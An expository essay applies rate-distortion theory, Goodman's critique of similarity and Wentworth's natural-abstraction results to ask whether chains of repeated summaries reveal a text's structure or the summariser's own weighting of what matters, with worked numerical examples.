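# The summariser's implicit distortion measure: do repeated summaries show what is in a text or what the summariser counts as important?

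## Lossy compression, distortion measures and the question about summaries

Lossy compression replaces a message with a shorter one from which nobody can fully recover the original. JPEG and MP3 files are small because the encoder discards detail, ideally detail that the viewer or listener would not miss. Lossless compression, as in a zip file, removes only redundancy, so the original can be recovered exactly. A summary is lossy because it shortens a document by leaving things out, and its quality depends on which things it leaves out.

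Rate-distortion theory is the part of information theory that deals with lossy compression. In *Elements of Information Theory*, Cover and Thomas (1991) start from a source distribution and a distortion measure, and ask for the shortest description that keeps the average distortion within some limit. The source distribution gives the probability of each message, and the distortion measure defines how serious each kind of loss is. The theory supplies neither, so someone who summarises a report acts on a view of which omissions are serious, even if they never put that view into words.

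### Rate, distortion and the function that links them

The source produces text t with probability p(t). In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the 1948 paper that founded information theory, Shannon worked with the whole set of possible messages because the designer of a system cannot know which one will be sent. How much a summary tells a reader likewise depends on what else the text might have contained.

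A summariser is any rule that turns a text into a shorter text. The rule may involve chance, since an editor might word the same story differently on different days. It is therefore described by conditional probabilities q(s|t), the probability of summary s given text t. A deterministic rule assigns probability 1 to a single summary for each text.

The rate measures how much of the text the summary carries. The usual measure is mutual information, in bits:

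I(T;S) = Σ p(t) q(s|t) log₂ [ q(s|t) / q(s) ]

The sum runs over all pairs of text and summary, and q(s) = Σ p(t) q(s|t) is the overall probability of summary s. The ratio is the probability of a summary given this text divided by its probability across all texts. If a summariser answers every report with "The report covers several matters", the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the rate is zero bits, whatever the sentence's length. If the summary identifies which of two equally likely answers to one question is correct, the ratio is 2 and the rate is one bit.

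The distortion measure is a function d(t,s) that assigns a non-negative penalty to each pair of text and summary. In the simplest case it is a table, like the matrix in Shannon's *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion* (1959), whose entries give the penalty for reproducing one letter as another. Shannon had already argued in an earlier paper that, under mild assumptions, any reasonable assessment of fidelity amounts to the average of such a function over the messages sent and received. His examples included the squared error, a squared error that weights some frequencies of a sound more heavily than others, and the proportion of spoken words that a listener misunderstands. The penalties need not be symmetrical. In a summary of a safety report, omitting a real warning can carry a far larger penalty than adding a needless one.

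Shannon also remarked that the structure of the ear and brain must "determine implicitly" an evaluation of speech and music. Nobody could write that evaluation down, but he thought that enough experiments could in principle reveal it. He was describing the listener's criteria, but the same idea can be applied to the summariser. A summariser's implicit distortion measure is the one for which its actual behaviour would be optimal.

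With these pieces in place, the rate-distortion function is the lowest rate at which the average distortion can stay within a limit D:

R(D) = min I(T;S), over all q(s|t) for which Σ p(t) q(s|t) d(t,s) ≤ D

For a fair coin, where each wrongly recorded toss counts as a distortion of 1, Cover and Thomas derive R(D) = 1 − H(D) for D up to one half, where H(D) = −D log₂ D − (1−D) log₂(1−D). A perfect record takes one bit per toss. Tolerating 11 errors in a hundred halves the rate, and at D = ½ the rate falls to zero because guessing is wrong only half the time. No scheme can achieve a rate below R(D), but schemes that encode long runs of tosses together can get arbitrarily close to it.

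Changing d changes the curve, and usually the best summariser too. Cover and Thomas give an example from speech. Shifting a recording slightly in time produces a large squared error, but the two versions sound much the same to a listener. An engineer who minimised squared error would use bits to preserve exact timing that no listener needs. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) concluded more generally, in *The information bottleneck method*, that "an arbitrary choice of the distortion function is in fact an arbitrary feature selection". They saw having to specify the function first as the main problem with the theory, because the features that matter are often not known in advance.

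### A version for texts

In the classical theory, the compressed form is only an index that a decoder uses to rebuild the source. The bits that encode a picture need not look like the picture, and only their number matters. People read a summary directly, without a decoder, so its content matters as well as its length.

Arda and Yener (2025), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Summarization*, adapt the theory to that case. Their summariser is a random mapping from texts to strings that are never longer than the text. Its rate is the smallest number R for which the summary always stays within R times the length of the text, and the distortion function compares the summary directly with the text. They then define

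R_S(D) = min (1/L̄) I(S;T | ℓ(T)), subject to an average distortion of at most D

where L̄ is the average length of a text and ℓ(T) the length of the particular text. The calculation treats that length as known, so a summary earns nothing for revealing it. Arda and Yener prove that no summariser with an average distortion of at most D can run at a rate below R_S(D). The theorem joins the two ways of measuring rate: the information that a summary must carry sets a floor under its relative length.

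Arda and Yener illustrate the definitions with four equally likely texts, 0000, 0001, 0011 and 0111, and four permitted summaries, 0, 1, 00 and 111. They stipulate a distortion for every pairing in a table. For example, 00 has a distortion of five as a summary of 0000 and zero as a summary of 0011, though nothing about the strings explains either number. With one letter allowed, the best summariser writes 0 for 0000 and 1 for the other three texts, and the average distortion is 0.75. The average falls to 0.25 with two letters and to zero with three.

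Suppose we swapped two entries in the table, so that shortening 0111 to 0 gave a distortion of 2 and shortening it to 1 gave a distortion of 3, instead of the reverse. The best one-letter summary of 0111 would switch from 1 to 0, although the string and the average distortion of 0.75 would stay the same.

Real articles do not come with a table, and Arda and Yener acknowledge that the best measure of similarity between a summary and a text remains an open research topic. For their experiment on news articles, they chose the squared distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from texts so that similar texts lie close together. They ran three summarising models on CNN/DailyMail, a standard collection of news stories. Two models tuned on that collection performed about equally well, and a third, tuned on different data, did worse. Arda and Yener take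 this as confirmation that the distance is a reliable distortion measure. Three models and one collection are limited evidence for that conclusion, and a measure that merely favoured the collection's style might rank the models the same way. The embedding model has also learned from its training which differences between texts count as small.

*Document Understanding, Measurement, and Manipulation Using Category Theory* (2025) instead measures rate as the length of the summary, in pages, words or lines, and distortion as the percentage of questions that the summary leaves unanswered. Varying the length gives a curve for each method of summarising, and comparing the curves ranks the methods. The list of questions replaces the cost table, and a different list could produce a different ranking.

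### A report with two facts

A small example shows the dependence on how errors are weighted. A report contains two independent yes/no facts, A and B, each equally likely to be yes or no, so each of the four possible reports has probability one quarter. A wrong answer about A adds 3 to the total distortion, and a wrong answer about B adds 1. If the summary leaves out a fact, the reader has to guess it and is wrong half the time.

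| Facts the summary keeps | Rate | Average cost (A = 3, B = 1) | Average cost (A = 1, B = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 bits | 2 | 2 |
| A only | 1 bit | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B only | 1 bit | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Both | 2 bits | 0 | 0 |

With room for one fact, the summariser should keep A. The reader then guesses only B, and the average distortion is ½ × 1 = 0.5. Keeping B would give an average distortion of ½ × 3 = 1.5. Swapping the weights means the summariser should keep B instead, although the four possible reports and their probabilities are the same in both columns.

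This treats each report on its own and each fact as either kept whole or dropped. Cover and Thomas stress that describing many items jointly is more efficient than describing them one at a time, even when the items are independent. If a summariser encoded a long run of two-fact reports as one block, using one bit per report, their formula for the coin gives a minimum average distortion of about 0.34 instead of 0.5. The best scheme would use roughly 0.8 of each bit for A and 0.2 for B, and would get A wrong in about 3 percent of reports and B in about 24 percent. "Keep A, drop B" is therefore a simplification of the theoretical optimum. In both versions the weights determine which fact gets the larger share of the bit, so exchanging them would give that share to B.

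### Three things that go by the name of "prior"

The claim that a summariser keeps A because of its priors can be true in one sense of "priors" and false in another, and the word has at least three possible senses here.

The source distribution is a prior over texts, which an analyst may know or only assume. In the example, it gives each of the four reports a probability of one quarter. It affects the choice of summary independently of the distortion weights. Suppose A is "yes" in nine reports out of ten, while B is still "yes" in half of them and the weights remain 3 and 1. A reader who hears nothing about A guesses "yes" and is wrong one time in ten, so leaving out A gives an average distortion of 0.3. Leaving out B still gives 0.5. The better summary now keeps B, although a mistake about A is as serious as before.

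The summary prior is the probability of each summary before the summariser has seen the text. It is the q(s) in the formula for mutual information. A summariser that always keeps A from the original report writes "A is true" half the time and "A is false" half the time, and never mentions B. The formula for an optimal summariser multiplies the summary prior by a factor that shrinks exponentially as distortion grows. In that formula, Tishby and colleagues derive the prior from the source and the summariser's own rule. Real writers also have habits, so a stock sentence may appear in many summaries because it is easy to write rather than because omitting it would matter to the reader.

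The distortion measure is a prior only in the sense that it is fixed before reading, for every possible pair of text and summary. It is not a probability distribution. The 3 and the 1 do not need to sum to any particular total, and no run of reports could show them to be false. Reading more reports could correct a summariser's misjudgement of how often A is "yes", but it would not by itself show how much a mistake about A matters.

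### Chains of summaries

Iterated summarisation feeds each summary back into the summariser that produced it. A fixed point is a text that the summariser returns unchanged. For example, if a summary has room for one fact, "A is true" is a fixed point for a summariser that selects A over other facts and has no other information. For a random summariser, the fixed point is a distribution π over texts that satisfies π(s) = Σₜ π(t) q(s|t), where q(s|t) is the probability of summarising t as s. Individual texts may still change at each step, but the distribution stays the same.

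If a chain of summaries settles, the final text may reflect structure in the original or the summariser's criteria. We can't use the two-fact report to tell which is true in general, because A and B have the same form and the same probabilities, so only the summariser's weights separate them. In most documents, the facts are less evenly matched. If one fact recurs in every paragraph, or ten other sentences make no sense without it, summarisers with quite different weights might all keep it.

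There are three views on what repeated summaries show. The first is that the distortion measure belongs to the summariser, so whatever survives a chain of summaries reveals what that summariser counts as important. The second is that the structure belongs to the text and the world, which contain natural abstractions, high-level summaries that many different learners would arrive at because of how the system being summarised is built. The third is that the reader's purpose sets the distortion measure, through what Tishby and colleagues call a relevance variable. This is a second quantity, such as the answer to the reader's question, that the summary must be informative about.

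## The view that the distortion measure belongs to the summariser

The argument that a summary records its maker's judgement starts from a gap in the mathematics. Tishby and colleagues complain that the choice of a distortion measure "is not part of the theory".

Tishby and colleagues use speech as their main example. The sound of speech carries orders of magnitude more information than a transcript of the words, so an engineer who wants only the words can discard nearly all of the signal, but not if the goal is to identify the speaker, because the transcript leaves out the voice. They thought it "virtually impossible" to write down the correct distortion function for sound. The features a listener picks out depend on the auditory system and on the sounds and utterances heard early in life. They expected the same difficulty in language processing.

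Tishby and colleagues considered it a defect that rate-distortion theory does not supply a distortion measure, and they proposed to remedy this with a relevance variable. A defender of the first view accepts their complaint but concludes that the measure must come from the summariser, since every lossy summary needs one and neither the text nor the theory provides it.

### Deriving the optimal summariser

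A summariser can lower its rate by discarding more, or lower its distortion by keeping more. To find the best compromise, add the two quantities together, with the trade-off parameter β as the price of distortion:

F = I(T;S) + β Σ p(t) q(s|t) d(t,s)

The derivation is simpler with natural logarithms, which give the rate in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). At β = 1, one unit of average distortion counts as much as one nat of rate. The optimal summariser is the set of probabilities q(s|t) that minimises F, subject to the probabilities of all summaries of each text adding up to 1.

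Suppose q(s|t) rises slightly for one text and one summary. Per unit of that rise, the rate term changes by p(t) ln[q(s|t)/q(s)] and the distortion term by p(t) β d(t,s). (Differentiating the rate also produces a +1 and, because q(s) rises too, a −1, which cancel.) The extra probability has to come from another summary of the same text. At the minimum no such transfer can reduce F, so the two changes must add up to the same value for every summary that the summariser uses for that text. Dividing by p(t) and writing the common value as −ln Z(t) gives

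ln[q(s|t)/q(s)] + β d(t,s) = −ln Z(t)

Taking exponentials then gives the rule that Tishby and colleagues state as their first theorem:

q(s|t) = q(s) exp(−β d(t,s)) / Z(t)

The formula multiplies the summary prior q(s) by an exponential factor that gets smaller the worse the summary would represent this particular text. At β = 1, one unit of distortion divides the prior by about 2.7, and three units divide it by about 20. Dividing by Z(t), the sum of q(s) exp(−β d(t,s)) over all the summaries, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

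When β is close to 0, the exponential factor is close to 1 for every summary, and the text has little effect on what the summariser writes. As β grows, the summariser concentrates on the summaries with the least distortion. β is also the steepness of the rate-distortion curve, so at β = 2, reducing average distortion by a small amount requires about twice that amount in extra nats.

The rule depends on the summary prior, and the summary prior is the average of the rule over all texts, so the two must be consistent. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm starts from a guess at the prior, computes the rule, averages the rule over the source to get a new prior, and repeats until neither changes. Tishby and colleagues point out that the algorithm has to be given the list of possible summaries. On the first view, the choice of list also depends on the summariser's judgement, since a writer who never considers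 mentioning some fact will leave it out at any value of β.

In 1948 Shannon had reached an exponential rule from the opposite direction, in which the probability of the original message given the received one falls exponentially with the distortion between them. He thought such formal solutions had little value because they were so hard to evaluate in particular cases. The report with two facts, however, is simple enough to work out by hand.

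### The two facts at β = 1

Suppose the summary gives one answer for A and one for B, and either may be wrong. The penalty is again 3 for a mistake about A and 1 for a mistake about B. The four reports are equally likely and the penalties are the same whether the correct answer is "yes" or "no", so the four summaries have equal prior probabilities, which cancel from the formula. The calculation for a report in which both answers are "yes" is as follows.

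| Summary | Distortion d | exp(−d) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A yes, B yes | 0 | 1.000 | 69.6% |
| A yes, B no | 1 | 0.368 | 25.6% |
| A no, B yes | 3 | 0.050 | 3.5% |
| A no, B no | 4 | 0.018 | 1.3% |

Each probability is the number in the third column divided by the column's total, 1.436. The summary is wrong about A in the last two rows, whose unrounded probabilities add up to 4.7 percent. It is wrong about B in the second and fourth rows, which total 26.9 percent. Applying the formula for the coin, 1 − H(D), to these error rates shows that the summary carries about 0.72 bits of information on A and 0.16 bits on B. A has three times the weight of B and receives four and a half times as many bits.

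Raising β to about 1.14 would bring the total to exactly one bit per report and match the error rates of the best block scheme.

If the weights are swapped, the error rates change places, and so do the 0.72 and 0.16 bits, but the total rate and the average distortion stay the same.

### Why similarity does not supply the weights

Asking for the summary most similar to the text would avoid the choice of weights only if similarity were a plain fact about two pieces of writing. A theorem that the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved in 1969 makes that hard to defend. He named it after Hans Christian Andersen's ugly duckling because it seems to imply that a duckling and a swan are as similar as two swans.

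Take three sentences and treat every way of grouping them as a property that they may share.

| Property | "The brake failed." | "The brake did not work." | "The car is red." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is an English sentence | yes | yes | yes |
| Mentions a brake | yes | yes | no |
| Has fewer than five words | yes | no | yes |
| Has more than three words | no | yes | yes |
| Has exactly three words | yes | no | no |
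| Contains "not" | no | yes | no |
| Mentions a car | no | no | yes |

These seven rows cover every possible grouping except the empty one. The first two sentences share two properties, being English and mentioning a brake. Each of the other two pairs also shares two. Any further property would pick out one of the same groups. By this count, "The brake failed" is no closer to "The brake did not work" than to "The car is red".

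The general result follows by the same reasoning. To build a group that contains two given objects out of n, we can include or leave out each of the other n − 2 objects, which gives 2 to the power n − 2 groups. That is 2 groups for three objects and 256 for ten, whichever pair we choose. In *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, Blumson extends the proof from groups of objects to all possible predicates. In the finite case, if resemblance is the number of properties two things share divided by the number that at least one of them has, every pair of distinguishable things scores one third.

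Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, later grouped this theorem with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it was examined before a certain date and found green, or if it was not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds examined after it. Watanabe offered a general theorem to cover both cases, which he described as a form of relativity arising from logic and language.

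The obvious reply is that "has exactly three words" should count for less than "mentions a brake". One could defend this by denying that every predicate corresponds to a genuine property, but Blumson shows that several versions of this don't help. If the only requirement is that a property has at least one instance, every pair still scores one third. If only the most specific predicates count, no two different things share any, so every pair scores zero. The philosopher David Armstrong allowed combinations such as "red and square" but no negative or either-or properties. That restriction also fails, because it leaves each object with a single property.

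Blumson's solution is to keep all the properties but weight them differently. The weights may be subjective degrees of importance, as Goodman thought, or objective degrees of naturalness, as David Lewis thought, and Blumson's argument does not depend on which. The ugly duckling theorem therefore supports part of the view that the distortion measure belongs to the summariser. It shows that judging similarity requires weights, but those weights might not come from the person judging.

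### Goodman on importance

Goodman (1972), in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, gives the three-object count himself and doubts that weighting properties by importance would rescue similarity, because importance is "a highly volatile matter" that changes with context and interest. At an airport check-in, a spectator may notice the bags' shape and colour, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passenger about their owner and destination. Which two bags are most alike therefore depends on who compares them and when.

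His other example has three glasses, two of colourless liquid and one of bright red. Most people would call the two colourless ones more alike until they learn that one holds water, the other holds hydrochloric acid, and the red one holds water with a drop of vegetable dye. For a thirsty person, the two glasses of water belong together. The summary "two clear liquids and one red" would describe every colour correctly but could still lead that person to drink acid.

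Goodman also argues that the word "similar" adds nothing once we have specified the respect in which things are similar. If two bags are similar in that each weighs twenty kilograms, we can just say that each weighs twenty kilograms. The claim that a summary is faithful to its text is likewise incomplete until someone says which differences would make it unfaithful, and people who agree on those differences already have a distortion measure.

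He takes the similarity of musical pitches or colours more seriously, where psychologists can ask people to compare many pairs and map the results. If several methods produce nearly the same map, he accepts it as a standard measure under those laboratory conditions. He adds that the results "create rather than reflect" a measure of similarity. The same could be said of the embedding distances that Arda and Yener used for news articles.

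Decock and Douven argue in *Similarity After Goodman* (2011) that Goodman's critique contains valuable insights but gives no reason to dismiss similarity altogether. They draw on psychological accounts that compare sets of features or place objects in a geometrical space. Their argument is compatible with the first view, which requires only that similarity depend on a weighting, not that it be useless for philosophy or science, as Goodman held.

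### From one summary to a chain

The extension of this view to repeated summaries has no obvious source. Tishby and colleagues analysed a single compression, and Watanabe and Goodman wrote about similarity in general, so a reader who wants the full argument has to combine their work.

On this view, the summariser applies the same penalties in each round, so a detail with a low penalty for omission is at risk every time. After several rounds, mostly the details with high penalties remain, so a chain of summaries should show the summariser's priorities more plainly than a single summary does.

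After five rounds at β = 1 in the two-fact report, for example, the summary still gives the right answer about A roughly 80 percent of the time, but about B only 51 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Swapping the weights would reverse these figures. Mistakes about A also build up, so with enough rounds the chain would lose both facts. The argument therefore supports a prediction only about which fact lasts longer.

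Even that prediction depends on the source. Suppose again that A is "yes" in nine reports out of ten, with the weights and β unchanged. The summary prior is then weighted heavily towards "yes", so the optimal summariser writes "yes" about 45 percent of the time when the true answer is "no". Overall it writes "no" in only 5.8 percent of summaries, and the information about A drops from 0.72 bits to 0.19.

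If each later round uses the same measure and β, with a prior fitted to the texts it receives, "no" about A appears in about 1.2 percent of the second-round summaries and in none from the third round onwards. The final "yes" is correct for nine originals in ten, but the chain would have produced it whatever the original's answer. The third summary is right about B roughly 55 percent of the time, even though B is less important than A by the summariser's measure. It therefore carries a little information about B and none about A.

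### A strong claim and a weak claim

The first view has a strong version, that repeated summaries show only what the summariser counts as important, and a weak version, that they always show this as well as what is in the text. The example with the uneven source counts against the strong version, because the weights and β are the same as before but a different fact lasts longer now that the reports have changed. An observer who saw only the last summaries, and did not know how often A was "yes", might conclude that the summariser gave A little weight.

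A defender could answer that the measure is still responsible, because a penalty of 30 for a mistake about A would have preserved nearly every "no". That is correct, but it shows only that the outcome depends on both the measure and the source. The strong claim requires the source to make no difference.

The weak claim is harder to avoid, because even treating all mistakes as equally serious is a judgement. Shannon noted that in his own theory of messages made up of separate symbols, he had "tacitly assumed" that fidelity meant the frequency of errors. If mistakes about A and B both cost 2, the optimal summariser at β = 1 gets each fact wrong in about 12 percent of reports and gives each about 0.47 bits. That equal division is right only if A matters no more than B.

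The word "always" needs some limits, because the weights make a difference only when the summariser has to leave something out. If the summary has room for both facts, every summariser that puts any weight on each of them will produce the same complete summary. Also, for any summariser, we can find a distortion measure that makes it optimal, so we learn little about a summariser from the fact that it has an implicit measure.

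Goodman's airport example also raises a doubt about whether the measure belongs to the summariser. The pilot attends to weight because the job requires it, and a different pilot would do the same. When the same pilot collects a suitcase after a holiday, the name on the label matters more than the weight. The measure belongs to the summariser, in the sense that the first view needs, only if some of the weighting stays the same when the task changes.

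## The view that the structure belongs to the text and the world

In a simple example, a summariser has one bit to describe a number that is equally likely to be 0, 1, 10 or 11. It can sort the numbers into two groups and report only the group, and the reader then makes one guess for the whole group. The table gives the average distortion under three measures. The odd/even measure is 1 if one of the guess and the number is odd and the other is even, and 0 otherwise.

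| Groups | Squared error | Absolute error | Odd/even error |
|---|---|---|---|
| {0, 1} and {10, 11} | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| {0, 10} and {1, 11} | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| {0, 11} and {1, 10} | 25.25 | 5 | 0.5 |

The best summary groups 0 with 1 and 10 with 11 under squared or absolute error, but groups 0 with 10 and 1 with 11 under the odd/even measure.

If the reader's guess has to be one of the four numbers, grouping 0 with 1 and 10 with 11 is the best choice under every measure that penalises larger errors more, which is why squared and absolute error agree. The reader has only two possible guesses, so at least two of the numbers will come back wrong, each by at least 1. Only this grouping achieves that minimum of two errors of 1. With the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, {0, 1} and {2, 3} would not be the only best choice, because {0} and {1, 2, 3} would do equally well if the reader guessed 2 for the second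 group.

The gap between 1 and 10 is a fact about the numbers, and it determines how anyone who cares about size will summarise them. People who think structure belongs to the text and the world expect most documents to contain gaps like this one. The odd/even column shows the limit of this argument, because oddness is also a fact about the numbers, and a summariser who cares only about oddness will ignore the gap.

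### Summaries that serve every loss

Statisticians have an exact account of when one summary is enough for people with different priorities. In the 1920s Ronald Fisher introduced the sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything the data can reveal about some unknown quantity. In symbols, a summary f(t) of a text t is sufficient for an unknown θ if

P(θ | t) = P(θ | f(t)) for every text t

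Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times to learn its bias, the probability of heads, and writes down HTHHTHHHTH. Seven heads and three tails can fall in 120 orders, all equally likely whatever the bias, so once we know there were seven heads, the order adds no information about the bias. If every bias was equally likely beforehand, recording the exact sequence takes about 8.4 bits on average, while recording only the number of heads takes about 3.5.

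A gambler choosing a stake, an engineer minimising squared error and an inspector checking only whether the coin is fair can all work from the number of heads. Their losses differ, but each depends only on the coin's bias and the person's decision.

In the early 1950s David Blackwell extended the idea to summaries that lose some information about θ. He counted one summary as at least as informative about θ as another if someone who had the first could produce the second from it without knowing θ, making random choices if necessary. He proved that this holds exactly when the first summary does at least as well in every decision problem whose loss depends only on θ and the decision. One direction is easy to prove, since anyone with the first summary can produce the second and act on that. It is harder to prove that if no such conversion exists, the second summary does better under some loss.

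The number of heads is at the top of this ordering. Anyone who knows that there were seven heads can pick one of the 120 possible sequences at random, and the invented record will be as useful for estimating the coin's bias as the real one.

Blackwell's ordering leaves many pairs of summaries unranked. In the report with two independent facts, A and B, nobody can derive the answer about either one from the answer about the other. If the unknown is the pair of facts, neither "keep A" nor "keep B" is better under every loss, which is why the better choice depended on the weights. If the unknown is A alone, "keep A" is at least as good as "keep B" under every loss.

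The guarantee also holds only if the summary is long enough to give the number of heads. With one bit for the ten tosses, the summariser can give that number only roughly, and the choice between "at least five heads" and "at least nine heads" depends on which mistakes are worse. The guarantee also applies only to a fixed unknown. Someone who suspects that the tosser invented the results would look for too many alternations between heads and tails, and the number of heads is not sufficient for that question.

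Sufficiency therefore requires choosing an unknown instead of choosing weights. To show that the world determines the summary, a defender of this view has to pick the unknown without appealing to anyone's interests. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed that for any part of the world, the unknown is whatever lies far from it.

### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth describes abstraction as summarising whatever information in one chunk of the world is relevant "far away". His natural abstraction hypothesis is that most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide range of minds converge on approximately the same ones. He adds that these summaries are usually much smaller than what they summarise, and that science could not work as it does unless this were often true.

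In *The Telephone Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) models the world as a game of Telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line. Let M₀ be the original message and Mₙ the version after n players. Each player hears only the latest version, so the messages form a Markov chain, meaning that once we know the latest version, the earlier ones don't help us predict the next.

In such a chain, the mutual information between M₀ and Mₙ can never rise or fall below zero, so it approaches a limit, and near that limit each further player loses almost no information. Suppose the message contains two independent yes/no facts, and every player repeats one correctly but gets the other wrong one time in ten. The information about the original starts at 2 bits and drops to 1.53 after one player, 1.08 after five and 1.01 after ten. The limit is one bit, which comes from the fact that every player repeats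 correctly.

Wentworth next argues that only a deterministic constraint can carry perfectly conserved information. A deterministic constraint is a quantity that has the same value whether one calculates it from a message or from the next message. Message length would be an example if every player preserved it exactly.

Wentworth then applies this to physics. Heat from a toaster reaches a distant thermometer through many layers of air, each of which acts as a player. For a box of gas, the messages are snapshots of all the molecules at successive times. Collisions soon scramble the details, but the energy, number of molecules and volume stay the same. He concludes that it is natural to describe a gas by these quantities, or equivalently by temperature, density and pressure, because nothing else about it helps with long-range prediction.

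### Lang's proof and his complaint

Leon Lang gave an exact version in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, for messages with finitely many possible values. For any n ≥ 1, the equality

I(Mₙ;M₀) = I(Mₙ₊₁;M₀)

holds if and only if there are functions fₙ and fₙ₊₁ such that

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1

and each function is a sufficient statistic of its message for M₀.

In the proof, fₙ(m) is the whole probability distribution over original messages, given that version n was m. Because the messages form a Markov chain, someone who knows version n learns nothing more about the original from version n + 1. If no information was lost between them, someone who knows version n + 1 also learns nothing more from version n. For any two versions that can occur together, the distribution given both is then the same as the distribution given either one, so the two separate distributions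 are equal, as the constraint requires. Conversely, if successive versions always give the same distribution over originals, the last player lost no information about the original.

That choice of f is also the basis of Lang's complaint. In a comment under *The Telephone Theorem*, he called the mathematics "pretty tautological", although he had not found the proof trivial. The distribution of M₀ given Mₙ contains, more or less by definition, all the information Mₙ carries about M₀, and a quantity that never rises and has a lower bound must level off. Lang thought Wentworth really wanted to replace the distributions with something like the volume of a box or an average of measurements, and had no idea how to find such quantities in general. He also noted that the theorem keeps M₀ fixed. It therefore does not show that one summary of a nearby object could be used to predict many different distant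 things.

In the appendix to *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) added that the theorem does not limit the size of the summary. If every player repeats the message perfectly, the theorem holds and the "summary" is the entire message. Yet Wentworth had cited the theorem as a reason to expect small summaries. He conceded in reply that his claim was too strong. Intuitions from physics had led him to treat deterministic constraints as if they were always few, which he now thought was arguably false in general.

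The constraint also doesn't have to hold exactly at any stage. In *The Telephone Theorem*, Wentworth gives the example of someone who cuts two pieces of string to match a first piece, throws the first away, cuts two more to match each of those, and so on. Every cut adds an independent random error of typical size σ, so no string exactly matches the one it was copied from. But because the errors partly cancel, the average length changes less and less from one generation to the next, and after any number of generations it still estimates the original length to within about σ. Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out that readers who know only a summary of the theorem could easily miss this and wrongly conclude that inexact constraints carry no information over long distances.

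I think Lang's complaint is a fair description of the theorem, and it matters for the dispute about summaries. The theorem describes the form of whatever lasts, but the content depends on how the players copy. The laws of physics do the copying in a gas, but the summariser does it in a chain of summaries.

### Redundant information

Wentworth later recast abstraction as redundant information, meaning information that many separate parts of a system each contain. For example, any small patch of a spinning gear gives a good estimate of the gear's speed, because the random motions of the patch's atoms average out. The path of a single atom isn't redundant, because you can't work it out from distant patches.

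He made the idea more precise with a procedure called resampling. It discards the value of one of the variables X₁, …, Xₙ, draws a new value from that variable's probability distribution given all the others, and repeats this with another variable. Information is redundant if it survives many rounds. If X₁ is a coin toss and X₂ is an accurate written record of it, each can be redrawn correctly from the other, so the result survives indefinitely. If the record is wrong one time in ten, errors build up, and after a hundred rounds almost no information about the original result remains.

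We can treat a report the same way, with its paragraphs as the variables. If someone deleted a paragraph, an editor could restore the date of an accident from the other paragraphs, but not the name of a witness who appeared only in the deleted one.

Chan, Lang and Jenner note that the definition fails when a system contains every variable exactly twice, because all of its information then counts as redundant. They suggest requiring the information to survive when several variables change at once, but they know of no principled way to decide how many. They also want clearer mathematics for very large systems, where the outcome can depend on whether the number of variables or the number of rounds grows faster.

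A further difficulty for summaries is that the most redundant parts of a text are not always the most important. A standard heading on every page is highly redundant. The sentence "The brake had failed an earlier inspection" may appear only once in a long report, but most readers would want it in the summary.

### Natural latents

The programme's clearest result concerns translation between two models of the same world. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observations, X₁ and X₂. Their models may explain the observations with different latent variables, which are quantities that a model uses but nobody observes directly. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

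Their answer depends on two conditions. A latent variable Λ satisfies mediation if X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know Λ. It satisfies redundancy if X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ on their own. A natural latent satisfies both. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is approximately a natural latent, because we can work it out from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and once we know it, the details of one chunk barely help us predict those of a distant chunk.

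The main theorem is that any latent variable that satisfies mediation determines every latent variable that satisfies redundancy. The exact case for two observations has a short proof. Let Λ be Bob's latent, which satisfies mediation, and let Λ′ be Alice's, which satisfies redundancy. We can calculate Λ′ from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone. Given Λ, the two results are independent, yet they are always the same. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so Λ leaves one possible value for Λ′.

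If Alice's latent is natural, any latent of Bob's that satisfies mediation can be translated into it. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could choose X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. For translation to work in either case, Alice's latent has to be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents, each latent determines the other.

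Suppose two newspapers report the same football match. Both give the winner. The first also mentions the scorer's home town and the second the weather, and these two details are unrelated. The winner is a natural latent, because either report reveals it and nothing else links them. Bob might prefer to explain the two reports by the winner together with the home town, but anyone who knew Bob's latent would still know the winner.

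The winner, which is the natural latent here, is a sufficient statistic of each report for predicting the other. By Blackwell's theorem, knowing the winner is therefore as good as having one whole report for any decision whose loss depends only on the other. The calculation uses no weights like the 3 and 1 in the two-fact report. But the natural latent would leave out the first newspaper's own detail even if that detail were that the referee had taken a bribe.

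#### Approximate cases

Exact natural latents are uncommon. Wentworth and Lorell show that one exists only if X₁ and X₂ are independent given the value of a deterministic constraint between them. If the two newspapers disagreed about the winner in one match out of ten, only a constant could be determined with certainty from each report alone, and a constant could not explain why they usually agree. If we used the first newspaper's version as the latent anyway, and both teams were equally likely to win, a reader of the second newspaper would still lack about 0.47 of the one bit needed to know that version.

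The theorem allows for smaller errors. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and two batches of 1,000 tosses. The median of a batch is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. Knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of only 0.058 bits about the first batch's median. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

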